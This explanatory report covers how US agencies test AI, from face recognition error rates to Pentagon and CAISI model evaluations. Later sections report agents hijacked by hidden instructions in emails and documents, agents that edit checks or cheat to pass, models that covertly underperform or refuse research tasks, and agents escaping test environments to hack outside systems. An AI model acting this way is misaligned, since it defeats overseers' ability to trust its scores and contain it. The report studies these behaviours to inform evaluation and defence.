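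### Face recognition on hidden photographs

GSA classifies the face matching in Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service, as high-impact. Face recognition has the longest record of government testing of any civilian use of AI.

NIST has tested vendors' algorithms since 2000. In its current programme, developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on photographs that the developers never see, including visa pictures, border photographs and police mugshots. The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. NIST then calculates two rates:

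false match rate = pairs of different people declared a match ÷ all pairs of different people

false non-match rate = pairs of the same person not declared a match ÷ all pairs of the same person

A false match could let an impostor into someone's account, while a false non-match locks out the account's owner. As with the raft detector, changing the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so either rate means little without the other. By 2025 the best algorithms missed fewer than 1 in 200 pairs of good-quality photographs of the same person, at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million.

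One in a million is strict enough for checking a traveller against a passport, but not for searching a large database. If the false match rate is f and the database holds N other people, the chance of at least one false match is roughly

1 − (1 − f)^N

If the false match rate is one in a million and the database holds a million people, a search has a 63 percent chance of returning at least one false match. Police who search a large database therefore need either a much higher match threshold or an investigator who treats each match only as a lead.

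NIST's best-known findings on demographic differences come from a 2019 study in which Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 face recognition algorithms on more than 18 million photographs of over 8 million people. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. Most algorithms had higher rates for African and East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones, and higher rates for women than for men. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that part of the difference comes from training data. False non-match rates varied much less. Some of the most accurate algorithms for database searches showed no detectable difference in false matches, so an agency has to look up the results for the algorithm it uses.

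Suppose the overall false match rate is one in 100,000, but one in 2,000 for older women from one region. An impostor from that group using another member's stolen passport would be 50 times as likely to get through as the overall rate implies.

### Face recognition with volunteers

NIST's test uses existing photographs, so it doesn't cover the process of taking them. The Department of Homeland Security tests that part at a site in Maryland, where volunteers walk up to a camera as they would at an airport. Testers measure how long each person takes, whether the camera gets a usable picture, whether the software identifies the person and how satisfied people are.

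In its 2020 test, the department combined six camera systems with ten matching algorithms and tried the 60 combinations on 582 volunteers. The median combination identified about 93 percent of people without masks and 77 percent of those with masks. The best identified nearly everyone without a mask and about 96 percent of those with one. A buyer who chose a good algorithm from NIST's results could therefore still get a poor system by pairing it with the wrong camera.

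The camera can also affect demographic differences. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019) studied 11 commercial systems from the department's 2018 test, matching every system's pictures with the same algorithm. People with darker skin generally took longer to get through and got lower similarity scores against their own earlier photographs. The effect on scores varied in size between systems and almost disappeared in the most accurate one. NIST's method could not have measured this, because it gives every algorithm the same pictures.

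Tests with volunteers are too small to measure rare errors. Comparing each of the 582 people with all the others gives 169,071 pairs. Even with no false matches, testers using the rule of three could rule out only false-match rates above about one in 56,000. That rule also assumes the pairs are independent, which they aren't, because each person appears in 581 of them. Volunteers also cooperate, while real travellers may be late, angry or holding a child. Neither kind of test covers what an officer does after a failed match, which may matter more to the traveller than the failure itself.

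Errors can be much more common when people photograph themselves at home. For a study that GSA ran with university researchers, Fatima and colleagues (2024) had 3,991 people try five commercial products that compare a selfie with an identity document. One of the better products wrongly rejected about 10.5 percent of genuine users, with no detectable difference between demographic groups. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others. At a rejection rate of 10.5 percent, 10,500 of every 100,000 genuine applicants would need another way to prove who they were. An agency that planned for the error rate of NIST's best algorithms, 1 in 200, would expect only 500.

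### NIST's new platform for other kinds of AI

In July 2026 NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which extends testing on hidden data beyond faces. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, an organisation can submit a dataset and a task to learn how leading models perform, and a developer can submit a model to learn how it compares with others. NIST keeps the data private, so developers can't train models on it.

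The launch included three tests. In the first, a model receives an electrical measurement of quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons, and gives the probabilities that it shows zero, one or two dots. In the second, it receives a picture of part of a human genome and determines whether software has correctly identified all the variants listed. In the third, it receives three video frames and answers yes or no to whether they show a public safety event.

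NIST's *AITE Test Results* gave scores for a single example model, an open-source one from autumn 2025. Lower scores are better, and the last column shows what a model could get without looking at the pictures:

| Test | Trials | Measure | Example model | Without looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 | About 0.22 |
| Genome variants | 10,000 | Average of two error rates | 0.56 | 0.50 |
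| Public safety | 3,000 | Weighted cost of errors | 0.07 | 1.00 |

The example model did worse than guessing on the genome test. A model that always answers yes makes every possible error of one kind and none of the other, which averages 0.50. On the quantum test, it also seems to have done worse than a model that gives each answer a probability of one third. (The 0.22 assumes that NIST averages the error over the three probabilities and that each picture has one right answer.)

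The public safety score looks excellent, but the formula needs a closer look. In the test's specification, NIST (2026) treats a false alarm as 20 times as costly as a missed event and assumes that 1 percent of cases are real events. The score then works out as

miss rate + 1,980 × false-alarm rate

where 1,980 is 20 × 0.99 ÷ 0.01. A model that always answers no misses everything and scores 1.

One false alarm in 3,000 trials would add at least 0.66 to the score, so a model that scored 0.07 must have had no false alarms and missed about 7 percent of the events. But by the rule of three, a model with no false alarms in 3,000 trials could still have a true false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. That rate would add almost 2 to its score, which would then be worse than the score of a model that never raises an alarm.

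NIST's 95 percent interval, from 0.03 to 0.10, doesn't reflect this risk because NIST calculates it by repeatedly drawing samples from the test results. Those results contain no false alarms, so the samples can't contain any either. The test would need many more ordinary scenes to support the score. A fire service might also reject the weighting, since missing a fire is usually worse than looking at a harmless picture.

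The videos are scripted, and when there is an event, the three frames show its start, middle and end. A camera system in a real city would have to find those moments itself. NIST's *FAQs* warn users not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, and state that NIST doesn't endorse any product. NIST (2026) hopes to eventually offer hundreds of tests. An agency that contributed its own data would get results much more relevant to its needs, but would still have to test the model with its staff.

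### How GSA checks the models on USAi

Most agencies can't build a test laboratory, so GSA does some of the testing for them. In August 2025 it launched USAi, a shared service on which federal staff can use and compare models from several companies. FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies* reports that before GSA makes a model available, it evaluates the model's safety (such as whether it produces hate speech), how well it answers questions, and how it stands up to red-teaming.

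GSA tests each model under different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. In *Government coders are studying whether major AI models*, Whitman told FedScoop that testers try the model with no system prompt, an ordinary one and a hostile one. A safety board then considers the results for a whole family of models. This saves time, but a new model in an approved family can behave differently from the older ones.

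Agencies can also use USAi to run standard sets of tests, compare models' answers side by side and export the results for an audit. In March 2026, GSA signed an agreement with CAISI to improve these methods. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) mentions guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards.

GSA began charging for USAi in September 2026. A GSA official said the agency handles "most of the boring work", including testing, so that others can "rapidly turn the key" (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*). GSA can reasonably run the tests that every agency needs, such as those for hate speech, but it can't know whether a model gives correct advice about survivors' pensions unless the pension agency supplies the questions and the right answers.

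The clearest public example of a bad result involves Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. A report by GSA staff found that Grok's safety failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" rather than being limited to unusual cases. Unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) said Grok stayed off USAi largely because of such concerns. A GSA official said the agency had followed its procedures and would keep Grok on its schedule, the list of products that agencies can buy.

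So GSA kept Grok off its shared service but continued to offer it for sale. These decisions may be consistent, because the report concerned the model without protective instructions or filters, which a buyer could add. But a buyer would need to know that they were necessary, and GSA had circulated the report among its own top officials.

### A suicide-prevention tool in daily use

The tests described so far measure what a model or product does. The Department of Veterans Affairs went further in testing REACH VET, a programme that uses a statistical model to find patients at high risk of suicide. Each month the model scores patients using their health records, and clinicians review the care of patients in the top 0.1 percent at each facility and contact them.

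McCarthy and colleagues (2021) evaluated the programme after it went into use, with data on 173,313 patients. They compared patients in the top group with patients just below the cut-off, and checked how the difference between the groups had changed since the programme began. Simply comparing patients before and after they were flagged would have been misleading, because people in a crisis often improve somewhat anyway.

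The programme was associated with more outpatient care, more written safety plans, fewer psychiatric admissions and fewer recorded suicide attempts. The study found no significant effect on deaths by suicide, but such deaths are rare even among high-risk patients, so it could have missed a useful effect.

For a health service, this is better evidence than an accuracy score because it covers what clinicians did with the model's list and what happened to the patients. It can't separate the model's contribution from the effect of the clinicians' calls, which might have helped other patients just as much. The department has since revised the model, so the results apply directly only to the older version.

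### Differences from military practice

The study of REACH VET resembles an operational test, but it came after the programme had started. Civilian agencies have no equivalent of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. They mostly appoint their own reviewers and make their own decisions, and GAO or an inspector general may audit them later.

Military rules are not always stricter than civilian ones in practice. While GSA was keeping Grok off USAi, the Pentagon was preparing to put it on its own AI platform. Senator Warren (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense asking whether the department had done any test and evaluation of Grok.

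Civilian rules focus more on people who never chose to use the system. The scouts testing the army's drone are trained soldiers, and their commander can order more training, but someone applying for a pension may have an old phone, poor English or a face the software handles badly. For some high-impact uses, GSA therefore requires tests with members of the public, checks for discrimination, notice to people the system has harmed, and a fallback when it fails, none of which a test of average accuracy covers.

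Civilian agencies also buy more software ready-made, which limits what they can demand from vendors. The Army can require access to training data in the contract for a custom-built drone. FedScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies their models for $1 a year in 2025. A single agency has little bargaining power at that price. GSA's clause gives agencies some bargaining power collectively, but they still have to write the test questions about their own work.

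## How are general-purpose models and agents tested for government use?

An agency can write test questions about its own work only if it knows what work the AI will do. It can't know that in advance when staff can use a chatbot for anything. The Pentagon's main rules on AI testing, in Department of Defense Manual 5000.101, don't help because they exclude generative AI and reinforcement learning. Large language models fall under both exclusions because they generate text and developers train them partly by reinforcement learning.

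A programme that builds a language model into a weapon still has to follow the general rules on operational testing, though it lacks the procedures written for AI, such as the secret test set and the criteria for retesting. The CDAO has published a toolkit for generative AI that may help a programme manager decide what to test, but it is advice and can't replace an operational test.

### Models already in use

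The Pentagon has given commercial models to much of its workforce. Its platform for them, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 and has had more than 1.7 million users, according to *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (Cody, 2026). At the end of August 2026, the department added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot whose testing Senator Warren had asked about.

Both products are accredited for Impact Level 5, so staff may use them with sensitive but unclassified information. That accreditation concerns how well a system protects data, so a supply officer can't infer from it that the chatbot will add up spare parts correctly. The department does not appear to have published any test of how well the models on GenAI.mil do the work people give them.

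Even less is public about classified networks. On May 1, 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the department raised the number of AI vendors authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the department has not expanded its evaluation staff and facilities to match. They also report that US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran.

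Secret tests may have come before any of this, but outsiders have little reason to assume that anyone ran a full operational test. A Pentagon board can now waive testing requirements that are not in statute, and the department's AI strategy calls for deploying new frontier models within 30 days of release.

### Why the usual process fits badly

The scouts' drone had a three-part requirement, and testers could check each part. A general-purpose chatbot has different requirements for each job its users give it, and a single overall score averages across them. A model that writes excellent memos but invents regulations could get the same score as one that is mediocre at both writing memos and citing regulations.

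General-purpose systems also accept an open-ended range of inputs. Testers could list the light, weather and height for a search aircraft and choose combinations to test, but they can't list everything an officer might paste into a text box, such as a 90-page contract half in Korean. The best sample of what people will ask is a log of what they have asked, which doesn't exist until the system is in use. A small trial with real staff can supply a first version.

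Vendors also update their models, which Kane and Chaudhry argue makes "test now, deploy forever" obsolete. If an evaluation takes three months and the vendor replaces the model every two months, the agency will always be using a version that nobody has finished testing. Part of the test therefore has to be quick enough to rerun on every version.

Published benchmarks are easy to rerun, but their questions leak into training data. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of a benchmark's problems and has also memorised the answers to 30 percent of them. It will score 72 percent (the memorised 30 percent, plus 60 percent of the remaining 70 percent), and a buyer can't tell how much of the score reflects ability.

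CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) may show this effect. On a public set of programming problems, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a private test that CAISI wrote, which involves rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 42 and 78, widening the gap from 6 points to 36. Leakage could explain part of the change, but the private test is also a different and apparently harder task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leakage.

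Agents are more likely to fail on longer tasks because each step is another chance to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and one mistake ruins the job, it will complete a 50-step job only about 61 percent of the time (0.99^50). To complete 95 percent of such jobs, it would need to get about 99.9 percent of steps right. Real agents do somewhat better than this arithmetic suggests because they can notice and repair mistakes. They can also reach the right result in an unacceptable way, for example by using a colleague's password to open a locked file. Testers therefore have to record each action as well as check the system's final state.

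### Testing one task at a time

A practical response is to approve a model for one job at a time. In a hypothetical example, a brigade's intelligence staff want a model that condenses ten reports from patrols, informants and allied forces into half a page every hour for the officer on watch.

"Summarise accurately" is too vague to test, so the analysts first define what counts as an error and how serious each kind is. They choose 200 past batches of reports that the vendor has never seen. Before reading any summaries, two analysts list the ten facts that a summary of each batch must contain. The model and a group of human analysts then summarise every batch, and graders mark the summaries without knowing who wrote them.

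| Error | Weight | Model | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a listed fact | 1 | 120 | 200 |
| Drops a caveat ("possibly 12 tanks" becomes "12 tanks") | 3 | 40 | 14 |
| Gets a number, place or name wrong | 3 | 20 | 24 |
| Presents one informant's two reports as independent | 5 | 12 | 4 |
| States something that is in none of the reports | 10 | 6 | 1 |

The score is:

error score = sum over error types of (number of errors × weight) ÷ number of summaries

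The model makes fewer errors than the analysts, 198 against 243, but its score is worse, at 2.1 per summary against 1.7. The result depends on the weights. If the staff doubled the weight for omissions, the two scores would be almost equal, at 2.70 and 2.72. The staff should settle the weights before they see the results. Otherwise, whoever wants to buy the model can adjust the weights until the model scores better.

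A total can also hide one intolerable kind of error, so invented facts need their own limit. Six of the 200 summaries (3 percent) contained an invented fact, with a confidence interval of about 1 to 6 percent. At 24 summaries a day, the watch officer would receive about five invented facts a week, though the true figure could be between two and eleven.

All 12 double-counting errors came from the 30 batches, out of 200, that contained two reports from one informant, a failure rate of 40 percent for those batches. The staff could fix this without changing the model by having ordinary software flag reports with the same source number. They would also want the test to include other difficult cases, such as a report that corrects an earlier one or a captured document containing hidden instructions to the model.

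Good summaries are useful only if they help officers make better or faster judgements. To find out, testers could give one group of officers the summaries with links to the originals and another group only the originals, then ask both where the enemy's artillery is. Evaluators call the difference in performance between people with and without a model "uplift". In November 2026, NIST published a draft on measuring it, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which is open for comment until February 22, 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the administration's current name for AI.)

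This kind of evaluation takes a lot of staff time. If two graders each spend 20 minutes on a summary, grading the model's 200 summaries takes 133 hours, and the result is out of date once the vendor updates the model. Staff could use another model to grade each new version and check a sample of its grades by hand, provided they know how often the grading model is wrong. A pass also covers only summarising, so the model would need another test before it translated intercepts or suggested targets.

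GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users have far too many tasks to test each one. The department could use its logs to find the most common tasks, test those and the most dangerous ones, and tell staff which uses testers have covered. It would still rely on staff to keep to those uses.

### CAISI's evaluations

CAISI works at the other end, measuring what a model can do across many subjects. NIST has since renamed it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but its evaluations up to September 2026 carry the old name. dig.watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports agreements with those three companies on testing models before release. The assessments it has published since 2025 are nearly all of Chinese models, with American ones for comparison:

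| Model | Date | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 2025 | Behind leading US models on performance and cost across 19 benchmarks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Most capable Chinese model at its release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About eight months behind the leading US models |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
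| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Better than GLM-5.2 at cyberattacks, well below the best US models |
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Most cyber-capable open-weight model |

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. The DeepSeek findings come from Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* and dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

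The GLM-5.2 report shows how CAISI gets such results. CAISI ran the model on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics, then combined the scores with those from older tests on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. For example, if one model solves half of a set of tasks (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points better solves 91 percent (odds of 10 to 1). By this measure GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

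Some of the benchmarks no longer distinguish the leading models. Every model scored at least 95 percent on three sets of school mathematics problems. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that its developer, Z.ai, recommends, so the wording of the prompt affected scores on those tests more than the choice of model did.

CAISI tested security separately by hiding hostile instructions in an agent's emails, calendar and documents. It tried 31 public attacks on separate practice cases, then used the best one for each situation. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated system that kept generating new attacks did better, though it needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, and fewer than against the US models. That second test is weaker evidence because it covered only one hostile task.

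When CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, the model refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking. But it refused none of the ten agent tasks, each of which involved building a working attack on a web browser's software. A tester who only asked questions in a chat window would have concluded that the safeguards were fairly good.

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be from about 2 to 40 percent. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real networks with good security would be harder to attack.

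GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent on the browser attacks in that assessment, but 21.4 percent in CAISI's own earlier report, with a standard error of 0.9. The difference is small but larger than chance would usually produce, so the set-up may have changed.

CAISI's neutrality is open to question, because its mission includes assessing "adversary" systems and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international AI standards, and it has published far more about Chinese models than about American ones. But others have reached similar results. The UK institute's separate tests found GLM-5.2 about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 a similar distance behind the best closed models. CAISI's measurements seem sound. The stronger complaint is about what it leaves unpublished,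 since these reports offer little help to an agency choosing between two American products.

CAISI also tested the American models with the companies' filters switched off, to find the most they could do. As with Fable 5, an agency that buys the ordinary version may get less help with the same tasks.

### What Executive Order 14409 adds

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed in June, gave several agencies 60 days, until August 1, to create a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

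Developers can ask the government whether a model meets the threshold. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order cannot be read as creating a licence or permit for new models. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

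Thirty days is enough to run automated benchmarks and have specialists attack a model, but hardly enough to plan and run a field test with typical users. The order calls for an assessment of how dangerous a model would be in the hands of a hacker, not for a field test. A model well below that danger threshold could still give users bad advice, for example about pensions.

Keeping the benchmark secret makes its questions much less likely to end up in training data, but it also prevents outside experts from checking whether the questions measure what they should. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides who meets it, and proposes that federally funded research centres do the assessing. Those centres already have secure facilities, so they could review the benchmark without publishing it.

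### When a capable model's score is wrong

Test designers usually assume that a model's score reflects its ability. This would be wrong if a model covertly did worse than it could on certain tasks, and testers could mistake the underperformance for inability. The UK AI Security Institute looked for such behaviour in an April 2026 study, summarised by the website Nexairi, that gave four models safety research to do. It found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models often refused the tasks. Open refusals are inconvenient, but testers can count them.

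The study concerned safety research, not ordinary government work. A military agency has its own reason to check, because a model that refuses some kinds of research might also object to some military tasks. It can give the model the same 300 planning tasks twice, once worded for a delivery company and once for an army. Suppose the model completes 210 in the company's wording and 171 in the army's. Most tasks come out the same way both times, so the useful evidence is in the 69 that don't:

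| | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Completed only in the company's wording | 54 |
| Completed only in the army's wording | 15 |

If the wording made no difference, those 69 should split about evenly, and a split as lopsided as 54 to 15 would happen by chance far less often than once in 10,000 tests. The agency would then know that the model can do the work and that something about the military wording lowers its performance. Testing only with the company's wording would have overstated how useful the model would be to the army.

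Scores can also be too high because a model cheats. An agent told to repair a program until it passes a check might edit the check instead. The UK institute reported cheating in its evaluations of frontier models in July 2026. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security laboratory Irregular in which that model broke its instructions. A tester who looks only at the final answers will count such runs as successes. Keeping the answers and the scoring software out of the agent's reach removes the easiest shortcuts, and someone should read the logs of a sample of successful runs as well as the failures. An agency might also report cheating separately, since an agent that fakes a passing check in a test may do the same with a safety inspection.

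### Keeping the test inside the test range

Testing AI agents can also cause real-world damage. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and independent security researchers revealed cases of AI agents escaping from test environments and hacking into outside systems, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a republished WIRED story.

A test range for AI agents needs physical protection, as a weapons range does. Telling an agent in its prompt to stay inside the range is not enough, because it may ignore the instruction or mistake a real system for part of the exercise. The safest arrangement is a network with no route to the outside. Before each run, testers should try to reach the outside with the same access as the agent, because settings may have changed since the last check. Passwords and keys in the range should work nowhere else.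 Someone outside the range should watch its traffic and be able to stop the run at once.

Isolation makes the test somewhat less realistic. An agent that normally looks up manuals or downloads tools will do worse without them, so its score may understate what it could do in actual use. Testers can put copies of the manuals and tools inside the range. They may also need a plan for notifying the owners of any system an agent reaches by mistake. NIST has since published key practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

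The incidents also suggest measuring how often an agent attacks systems outside the exercise. Testers can place a decoy in the closed range, such as a server with clear signs that it belongs to an uninvolved hospital, and count the runs in which the agent attacks it. If that happens in 3 runs out of 100, an agency planning to use the agent on live networks would learn of a risk that a score for successful attacks leaves out. A decoy can't fully settle how the agent would behave outside the range, because a model that recognises the exercise may treat everything in it, including the hospital server, as a permitted target.

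## Who does the testing, and how independent are the testers?

Someone has to put the decoy hospital in the test range and decide how many attacks on it are too many. If that person works for the model's vendor, or for an official who has promised to have the agent in use by spring, the commander may hear about the 3 attacks in 100 runs with a reassuring explanation attached, or never hear about them. Several kinds of organisation test AI for the US military:

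| Tester | Who pays | Who sees the results | Power to stop a deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company, or the government under a development contract | The company, and the government as far as the contract requires | Can decline to supply the product |
| Programme office | Its own programme budget | Its managers and the milestone decision authority | Can hold a system back, but a superior can overrule it |
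| Service test agency | The service, with programmes usually covering much of the cost of their own tests | The service's leaders, the programme and, for larger systems, the operational test office | None, though a bad report carries weight |
| Operational test office | Congress, through a separate budget line | The Secretary of Defense and Congress | Can reject a test plan, but cannot veto use |
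| CDAO | The department's budget | The CDAO and the unit using the system | Over tools it supplies itself; elsewhere it mostly advises |
| Contractor hired to test | The office that hires it | That office | None |

Suppose the Army's test agency reports that the scouts' drone misses three in ten vehicles under camouflage nets. The vendor has an interest in calling this minor, and the programme manager has a schedule to keep. The milestone decision authority can approve the drone anyway, and no tester in the table can ground it. If the drone is on the oversight list, the operational test office can refuse to approve a test plan that has no hidden vehicles, and it can tell Congress what happened.

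The law gives testers more leverage over major weapons. A major programme can't go into full production until it has completed an operational test and the Director has reported on it. The system's contractor can take part in that test only by doing jobs it would do in combat, such as maintenance, and companies that helped develop the system generally can't help set the criteria for judging it. These protections mostly don't cover a chatbot subscription, which has no production line and is unlikely to count as a major weapons programme.

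### The cut to the operational test office

On May 27, 2025, five months after the Pentagon issued its manual on testing AI, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. The office previously had 82 civilians and 12 military staff, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), so the order cut the total by 52 percent, from 94 to 45.

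Hegseth's order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended the office's contractor support within a week. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary. Hegseth justified the order by citing an internal review, which had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons.

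The order puts the savings at more than $300 million a year, without a breakdown. Cutting 49 posts would save only about $15 million, even at $300,000 a post, so the rest would have to come from spending less on contractors or doing less work. A former senior official told DefenseScoop that the order did not explain who had done the review, why the office should keep exactly 30 civilians or how the savings were calculated.

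The effect of the cut depends on what the contractors did. If they duplicated the services' paperwork, the troops have lost little. If they were the analysts who could tell whether a secret test set resembled real operations, the office has lost some of its ability to judge AI. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicts that faulty weapons will eventually waste far more money than the cut saves. The Javelin's wiring harness makes that plausible, but it is still a prediction, and faults that nobody looked for are hard to count.

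The Director's powers under the law are unchanged, but 45 people can't read test plans as closely as 94 people with contractors behind them.

### The CDAO's new chain of command

In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The office had previously reported directly to the Deputy Secretary, according to GAO. The Under Secretary already supplied independent analyses of test data to the officials who approve programmes, and since January 2026 has run a board that can waive testing requirements.

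One official is therefore responsible for getting AI adopted quickly, advising whether programmes have tested it enough, and excusing programmes from tests. This may speed up decisions, and a careful Under Secretary could put knowledge from all three roles to good use. But it is uncomfortably close to the arrangement Congress objected to in 1983, in which the people buying weapons oversaw the tests.

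The CDAO's Responsible AI Division is responsible for building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. The GAO found that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). CDAO officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the others while it was being restructured (EconoTimes, 2026, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*). In April, 29 of the 64 lines of work in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still unfinished.

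The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February, or 126 for each filled post, and officials believed the true number was higher. The services and agencies carry out the testing, so the division's empty posts mainly mean less help for programme offices that have never tested a model.

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI system each. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output once it was in use, and four had not identified any operational risks. GAO warns that these ten cases can't represent the whole department. The survey ran from June to August 2025, so it can't show the effects of the CDAO's move or of the strategy that followed.

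### The case for speed

The Department of War (2026), in its AI strategy of January 9, 2026, directed the CDAO to get the latest models into use within 30 days of their public release. A vendor's ability to support this is to be "a primary procurement criterion". The strategy lists test and evaluation among "blockers", along with contracting, hiring and restrictions on data sharing. A monthly Barrier Removal Board, set up by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, can waive any non-statutory requirement. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks".

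The reasoning is that delay also leads to deaths, though no test report records them. The strategy treats military AI as a race and concludes that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". It doesn't estimate either risk, but some of the evidence on AI progress supports its conclusion. CAISI found in July 2026 that a Chinese model anyone could download was about as capable as one OpenAI had released six months earlier. A military that takes six months to clear a model may therefore start using it when its opponents can get an equally good one for free. Older models also have weaknesses that have been fixed in newer ones.

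The strategy proposes replacing slow tests with field trials, in which units would try AI, send back comments within days and get frequent updates. This has merit because soldiers find faults that laboratory testers would not think of.

But user comments have the same gap as the monitoring of the scouts' drone, because nobody reports a vehicle they never saw. The strategy also relies mainly on figures for usage and mission impact to decide which AI projects keep their funding. Usage is a poor guide to quality. The mechanics who saw the gearbox model's reasons followed it more often but were right no more often. Mission impact is a much better measure, as long as someone compares units using the tool with similar units that don't have it.

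The board can't waive the operational tests that the law requires for major weapons. The secret test set, the data cards and the criteria for retesting all come from a department manual, so the board could presumably waive those. The department does not appear to have published the board's decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether the board has been cancelling tests or mostly cutting paperwork.

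Thirty days, or roughly 21 working days, is enough for some testing. Marking the 200 summaries in the brigade's test would take two graders about 11 working days, at six hours a day. The brigade could check one task on each new model, perhaps two, but probably only if it had the questions and marking scheme ready beforehand.

### The reply

Kane and Chaudhry accept much of this, and write that removing many of the old barriers was long overdue. But they criticize the department for clearing the way for AI without building the capacity to evaluate it. They add that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects and has said nothing about their progress. They also argue that a rushed evaluation defeats its purpose, because operators learn not to trust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and then work around it.

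That last argument is weaker than it looks, because staff already use GenAI.mil heavily without any published test of its models' work. People will evidently use a model before anyone has established what it does well and badly. Over-reliance seems the greater danger, which Kane and Chaudhry also warn about. Their main figures on errors come from a 2025 benchmark, on which models invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the questions were not much like a staff officer's work. The missed deadline suggests that ordering people to move faster did not work, but it doesn't show that more testing would have helped.

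They make a stronger case against NSPM-11, which they criticise for naming no office responsible for assurance and directing no money to it. The White House told the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard test methods by October 3, 2026, but the memorandum does not name anyone to run the tests.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, published *Safe and Effective* in March 2025, before both the staff cut and the strategy. Its recommendations therefore aren't evidence about the effects of either, but they do show how much of the dispute could be avoided. *Safe and Effective* recommends contracts that require vendors to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers don't run into "hidden AI". For example, if the maker of the scouts' drone had replaced its ordinary autopilot with a learned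 one without telling the Army, the Army's testers might have planned the wrong tests. The paper also recommends that the department supply programmes with shared, validated simulations and adapt its safety rules for test ranges to uncrewed systems. Both changes could make testing faster.

The two sides disagree about what should happen on day 30 if the evidence isn't ready. Under the strategy, the new model goes into use. Kane and Chaudhry's argument implies that the department should delay it or that staff should use it only for tested tasks. Neither side has the data to settle this. The department could collect some by giving a new model to half of a group of similar offices after 30 days and to the other half after 90, then comparing their errors and time saved.

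### When the tester is a company

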